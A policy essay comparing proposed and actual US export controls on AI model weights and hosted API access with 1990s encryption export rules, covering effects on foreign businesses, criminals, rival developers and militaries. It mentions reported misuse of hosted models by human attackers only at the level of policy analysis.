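In 1996, an insurance company in São Paulo that bought standard American software got 40-bit keys. Under a weight control, the same company could use the newest American model through the API on the day it came out. Running its own copy of a trillion-weight model would take at least 13 H100 chips and staff to maintain them, which makes little sense for summarizing a few thousand claims a day.

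Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, made a similar point to a US government inquiry in its *2024 NTIA Response* (2024). For uses that need no special customization, a managed API makes a model far more widely available, whether or not anyone can download the weights. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, adds that an open-weight model may be useless to people who lack the hardware or a convenient interface, or whose language it handles badly.

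Businesses that can't share their data with a foreign API provider would lose more. Privacy law may forbid a hospital to send its records to a foreign company, for example, and the hospital can't hide them from the provider, whose computers have to read a prompt to answer it. The encryption rules likewise left foreign companies' data readable to others by denying those companies a copy of the product. The January 2025 rule reduced the problem by letting American developers run models in their own secure data centers in most countries.

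Customers also depend on the service staying available. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days in June 2026, and a company with its own copy of the weights could have kept using the model.

### A criminal group

In the 1990s, export controls on encryption worked mostly against careless criminals. The US government could easily read messages that a gang sent with ordinary export software, but a gang that took some care could get PGP from a European server instead, with no disadvantage.

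Criminals can use hosted AI models too. Solaiman cites the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025 after using ChatGPT. He was an American in the United States, so no export control would have applied to him, but the case shows that an easy-to-use interface also helps dangerous people use a model. Anthropic described a more relevant case in August 2025. A hacker had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand money from them, until Anthropic found out and banned the accounts.

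A control on Claude's weights would not have prevented those thefts. But if the hacker had been able to get a copy of the weights, Anthropic could not have seen or stopped the attacks. The Center for a New American Security (2024), a think tank, made this general argument for hosted access in its response to the inquiry that Hugging Face also answered.

A control on the weights works against criminals only indirectly. Thieves don't apply for export licenses, but the control limits how many companies hold a copy they could steal. Criminals can also use open-weight models. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advises the Commerce Department, wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos within months.

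If so, a weight control stops criminals from using the best hacking models unsupervised for perhaps a year. That helps if people use the time to fix their software. But the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that concentrating on who can use advanced models may draw money and political attention away from patching and better infrastructure.

### A rival developer

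In 1996, a British software company could write its own encryption product from published algorithms, and US export rules helped it by keeping the strong version of its American competitor's product out of its market.

An AI developer would learn much more from a competitor's weights than from API access. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study from the Georgetown University research center CSET, identifies eight ways researchers use AI models. Five require the weights, including compressing a model to run more efficiently and combining it with other models. Two more, fine-tuning a model for a particular task and examining its internals, mostly require them. A rival with only API access therefore can't do most of what researchers do with models.

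A company that can't get a model's weights can still train its own model on the answers it gets through the API. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16, 2026, according to a Just Security article. Kimi K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models. US officials quickly accused Moonshot of illegally using output from an American model. Outsiders can't tell how much that output contributed to Kimi K3.

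On July 27, Moonshot published the weights. If the accusation is right, some of what Moonshot learned through an American API is now in a file that any criminal group or army can download and run without supervision. A control on the American model's weights does not block that route.

### A military or intelligence service

Large states had their own cryptographers in the 1990s, so the encryption rules denied their armed forces little. Smaller states often bought equipment from abroad, which could expose their messages. More than 100 governments bought cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so they could read the messages.

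An army that relies on an American API runs a similar risk, though it knows who owns the company. The provider could read its planners' prompts and close their account on the first day of a war. The Bureau of Industry and Security later recalled that when it restricted advanced chips in October 2022, it expected foreign militaries to use AI for planning, logistics, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. Much of that work is secret, and some of it happens where there is no reliable internet connection.

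Those drawbacks matter less for office work and espionage. The Moonshot customer whose surveillance data reached Anthropic probably didn't know an American model was answering. Anthropic linked that customer to the Chinese military. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them before being discovered. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the victims.

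State intelligence services are also the users most able to steal a copy of the weights, and a license requirement won't stop them. China's armed forces can run Chinese open-weight models privately, so a control on American weights denies them only whatever lead the American models have, and only for as long as China fails to steal the weights.

### The case for controlling only the copy

BIS based its January 2025 rule on the reasoning that a provider can correct a mistake with a hosted model, but nobody can correct one after the weights have been exported. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) compares hosted access with arms sales. A fighter aircraft stays much the same after delivery, but the provider of a hosted model can keep changing what the model does and who can use it.

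An open API also earns money, which helps American developers pay for their next models, and it may bring influence too. An August 2026 article from AEI, a conservative think tank, argues that the United States became the world's technological leader by making innovations such as operating systems and cloud computing indispensable abroad. AI models may be easier to replace. Switching operating systems can take a company years, while a customer who uses a model through an API can sometimes switch by changing a few lines of code.

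The provider also has a record of what foreign users do. Anthropic could describe the extortion and espionage cases only because the requests had passed through its servers. But Just Security points out that someone who prompts a public model leaves very little evidence that others could find without the provider's help. Investigators therefore depend heavily on the provider to keep records and search them.

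The Carnegie Endowment (2024) divides American thinking about AI exports into three strategies:

- Control means keeping powerful AI from rivals even at the cost of sales. It appeals to national security officials and to analysts who expect dramatic progress soon.
- Diffusion means getting American AI into foreign markets quickly. Its supporters are mainly businesses and analysts who expect slower progress.
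- Leverage means trading access for concessions. It attracts people who want international AI safety standards, as well as more traditional foreign policy specialists.

Controlling the weights while leaving the API open offers something to all three groups, because customers can buy the service without getting a copy of the model, and the government can still cut off their access. But each time a government cuts off a customer to gain leverage, other customers have more reason to avoid American models, which hurts diffusion. Chicago Policy Review therefore recommends reserving revocation for emergencies.

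### Answers that cross the border

The simplest argument against relying on a weight control is that a foreign adversary can benefit from a model without having its weights. Just Security describes a hypothetical weapons engineer who could use a future model as a technical consultant at any hour. Unlike a stolen blueprint, the model could revise a design and work out why it fails.

Supporters of a weight control can accept this argument, since BIS never meant its rule to stop individual answers. But the argument shows that a government can't rely on a weight control alone, especially if it can't check how well the provider's filters work.

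Closing the API would not clearly be better. An adversary who loses access to one model can move to another, perhaps one whose provider doesn't share information with the US government. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Chinese developers "kept right at it with GPT-5.5 and other highly capable models", Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. Shutting Chinese developers out of every American model would deny them more, but they would still have their own models, and American companies would no longer see what they were asking.

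### The comparison with encryption

Critics of the June 2026 order almost immediately compared it to the encryption rules of the 1990s, whose opponents wore T-shirts printed with encryption code and a warning that the shirt was a munition. Moussouris proposed a new version with the words "fix this code", because that request was central to the technique that had alarmed officials. LMG Security's *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026), a security company's blog post, concludes that a ban moves a capability elsewhere without eliminating it. It advises companies to assume that attackers already have equally good AI.

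Moussouris uses the encryption comparison to argue that controls weaken the country that imposes them. The encryption rules left browsers with weak ciphers that attackers could exploit, and the filters that Anthropic added to get Fable 5 back now block some ordinary defensive work. The FREAK attack supports the claim about browsers. But the filters followed an order against a service, and a control on the weights needn't lead to either. If the government controlled only copies of the weights, defenders in Canada or Japan would keep their access to the model. On this point, the encryption comparison supports leaving the API open more than it supports leaving the weights uncontrolled.

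Moussouris also cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to their list, in language so broad that it covered people reporting security flaws or responding to attacks. Moussouris helped negotiate exemptions over several years. Meanwhile, companies kept selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. That failure was partly a choice, since Israel's defense ministry licensed the exports of NSO Group, which makes the best-known spyware, Pegasus.

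The Wassenaar case is a fair warning about careless drafting and lenient licensing. But model weights are easier to define than intrusion software, and developers can report a flaw without exchanging weights.

The comparison with encryption fails when people can use a model without having a copy of it. In 1996, a rule that kept foreigners from getting a copy of an encryption product also kept them from using it, and a single leak defeated both purposes. A government can let foreigners use a hosted model every day while the weights stay where they are. LMG Security's claim that the model, "like the math before it, is already global" also goes too far, because nobody has published the weights of the best closed models, although similar abilities do spread later.

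Chicago Policy Review expects Washington to move toward "export-grade intelligence", in which allies get hosted models that are weaker, released later or more closely monitored than the American versions. The export-grade browsers of the 1990s already contained strong encryption, which McKay's Fortify could switch on. No such patch would work on an export-grade hosted model, because the stronger version would never reach the user's computer. A foreign customer would need access to an American account, which many already get through resellers.

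### Publishing as a way out

The January 2025 rule exempted published weights. Barath Harithas argued the next month, in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, that this gave developers a reason to publish. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.)

Harithas doubted that many companies could avoid the rule this way. Most countries outside the favored group lacked enough chips to train a model that the rule would cover, so a company there would have had to rent them. The owner of the chips could not have verified in advance that the company would publish the model, and might have refused the risk. Harithas thought the restrictions might instead encourage people to develop open-weight models that need less computing power, or to build on Chinese ones.

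The prospect of losing revenue also discourages publication. A developer that depends on API sales would be giving away its product to avoid a license application. The incentive to publish is stronger for a company that has few paying customers or is backed by a government that wants influence more than revenue.

BIS never enforced the rule, so no one can say how many developers would have published their weights because of it. One of BIS's reasons for the exemption was its judgment in January 2025 that the best open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones. That reason is weaker now, because 18 months later the open-weight model Kimi K3 was near the top of the benchmarks. Since the rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, it might cover very few models today if it were in force.

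### Customers who look elsewhere

A weight control leaves foreign customers dependent on a service that someone else can end. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Cameron Kerry (2026) compares the June order with Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of documents about American surveillance, which happened while Kerry was acting secretary of commerce. After the leak, Europeans began looking for alternatives to American technology, and their distrust lasted. The European Union's highest court has since struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Kerry reports that 46 countries are now putting public money into some 135 projects to build AI under their own control.

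American companies still supply most of Europe's cloud computing, so distrust after 2013 did not drive customers away in large numbers. Leaving may be easier this time because customers can download a capable replacement.

Competitors used the order to promote their own models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and advertised access without borders. Japan's Sakana promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. The companies must have been building these models well before the order, so it affected their marketing more than their decision to build.

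Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that in 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. That figure overstates the shift. OpenRouter's customers are the ones most likely to shop around, and most of the growth must have come before June. Low prices probably explain much of that growth.

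A customer who downloads a Chinese model can keep that version for good but may need Beijing's cooperation to get the next one. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television said on October 22, 2026, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. According to Chicago Policy Review, turning to China would leave Europe more dependent than it is now. That seems plausible for updates and support but less convincing for a model already running on a company's own machines, because no government can switch that copy off.

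The United States could make its hosted models more attractive by promising not to withdraw them suddenly. Chicago Policy Review proposes an agreement that would tell allies what determines their level of access, when Washington can restrict it, and what protection they have against an abrupt cutoff. In return, allies would accept common security standards and limits on passing the technology to others. The promise would have to be much firmer than the letter that ended the June controls.

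### Four combinations of controls

A government can control a model's weights, remote access to the model, both, or neither. The United States has tried three of these four combinations since January 2025, and Moonshot's publication of Kimi K3 is an example of the remaining one.

| Copy | Service | Example | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | Kimi K3, from July 27, 2026 | Nothing, for anyone with the hardware or the price of access |
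| Controlled | Free | BIS's weight rule of January 15, 2025, which it never enforced | Private transfers of weights to most companies outside the favored countries |
| Controlled | Controlled | The order of June 12, 2026, on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All foreign use without a license and, in practice, American use too |
| Free | Partly controlled | BIS's rule of November 19, 2026, on rented chips | Large rentals of advanced chips abroad by companies headquartered in China and other listed places |

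China's draft of October 2026 would be a second example of a rule that controls copies but not remote use. The encryption rules of December 1996 also did this on paper, but hosted encryption was of so little use that the rules had nearly the same effect as controlling both.

The November 2026 rule nearly reverses the one it replaced. BIS removed the control on weights and brought the rules on remote access to chips closer to what its press release calls its "existing controls on the physical shipment" of the hardware. BIS does not mention hosted models in the release.

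A customer in São Paulo can still use American closed models remotely but generally cannot get the weights. This is much the same arrangement that BIS designed in January 2025, and it persists because the developers mostly choose to sell the service and keep the weights.
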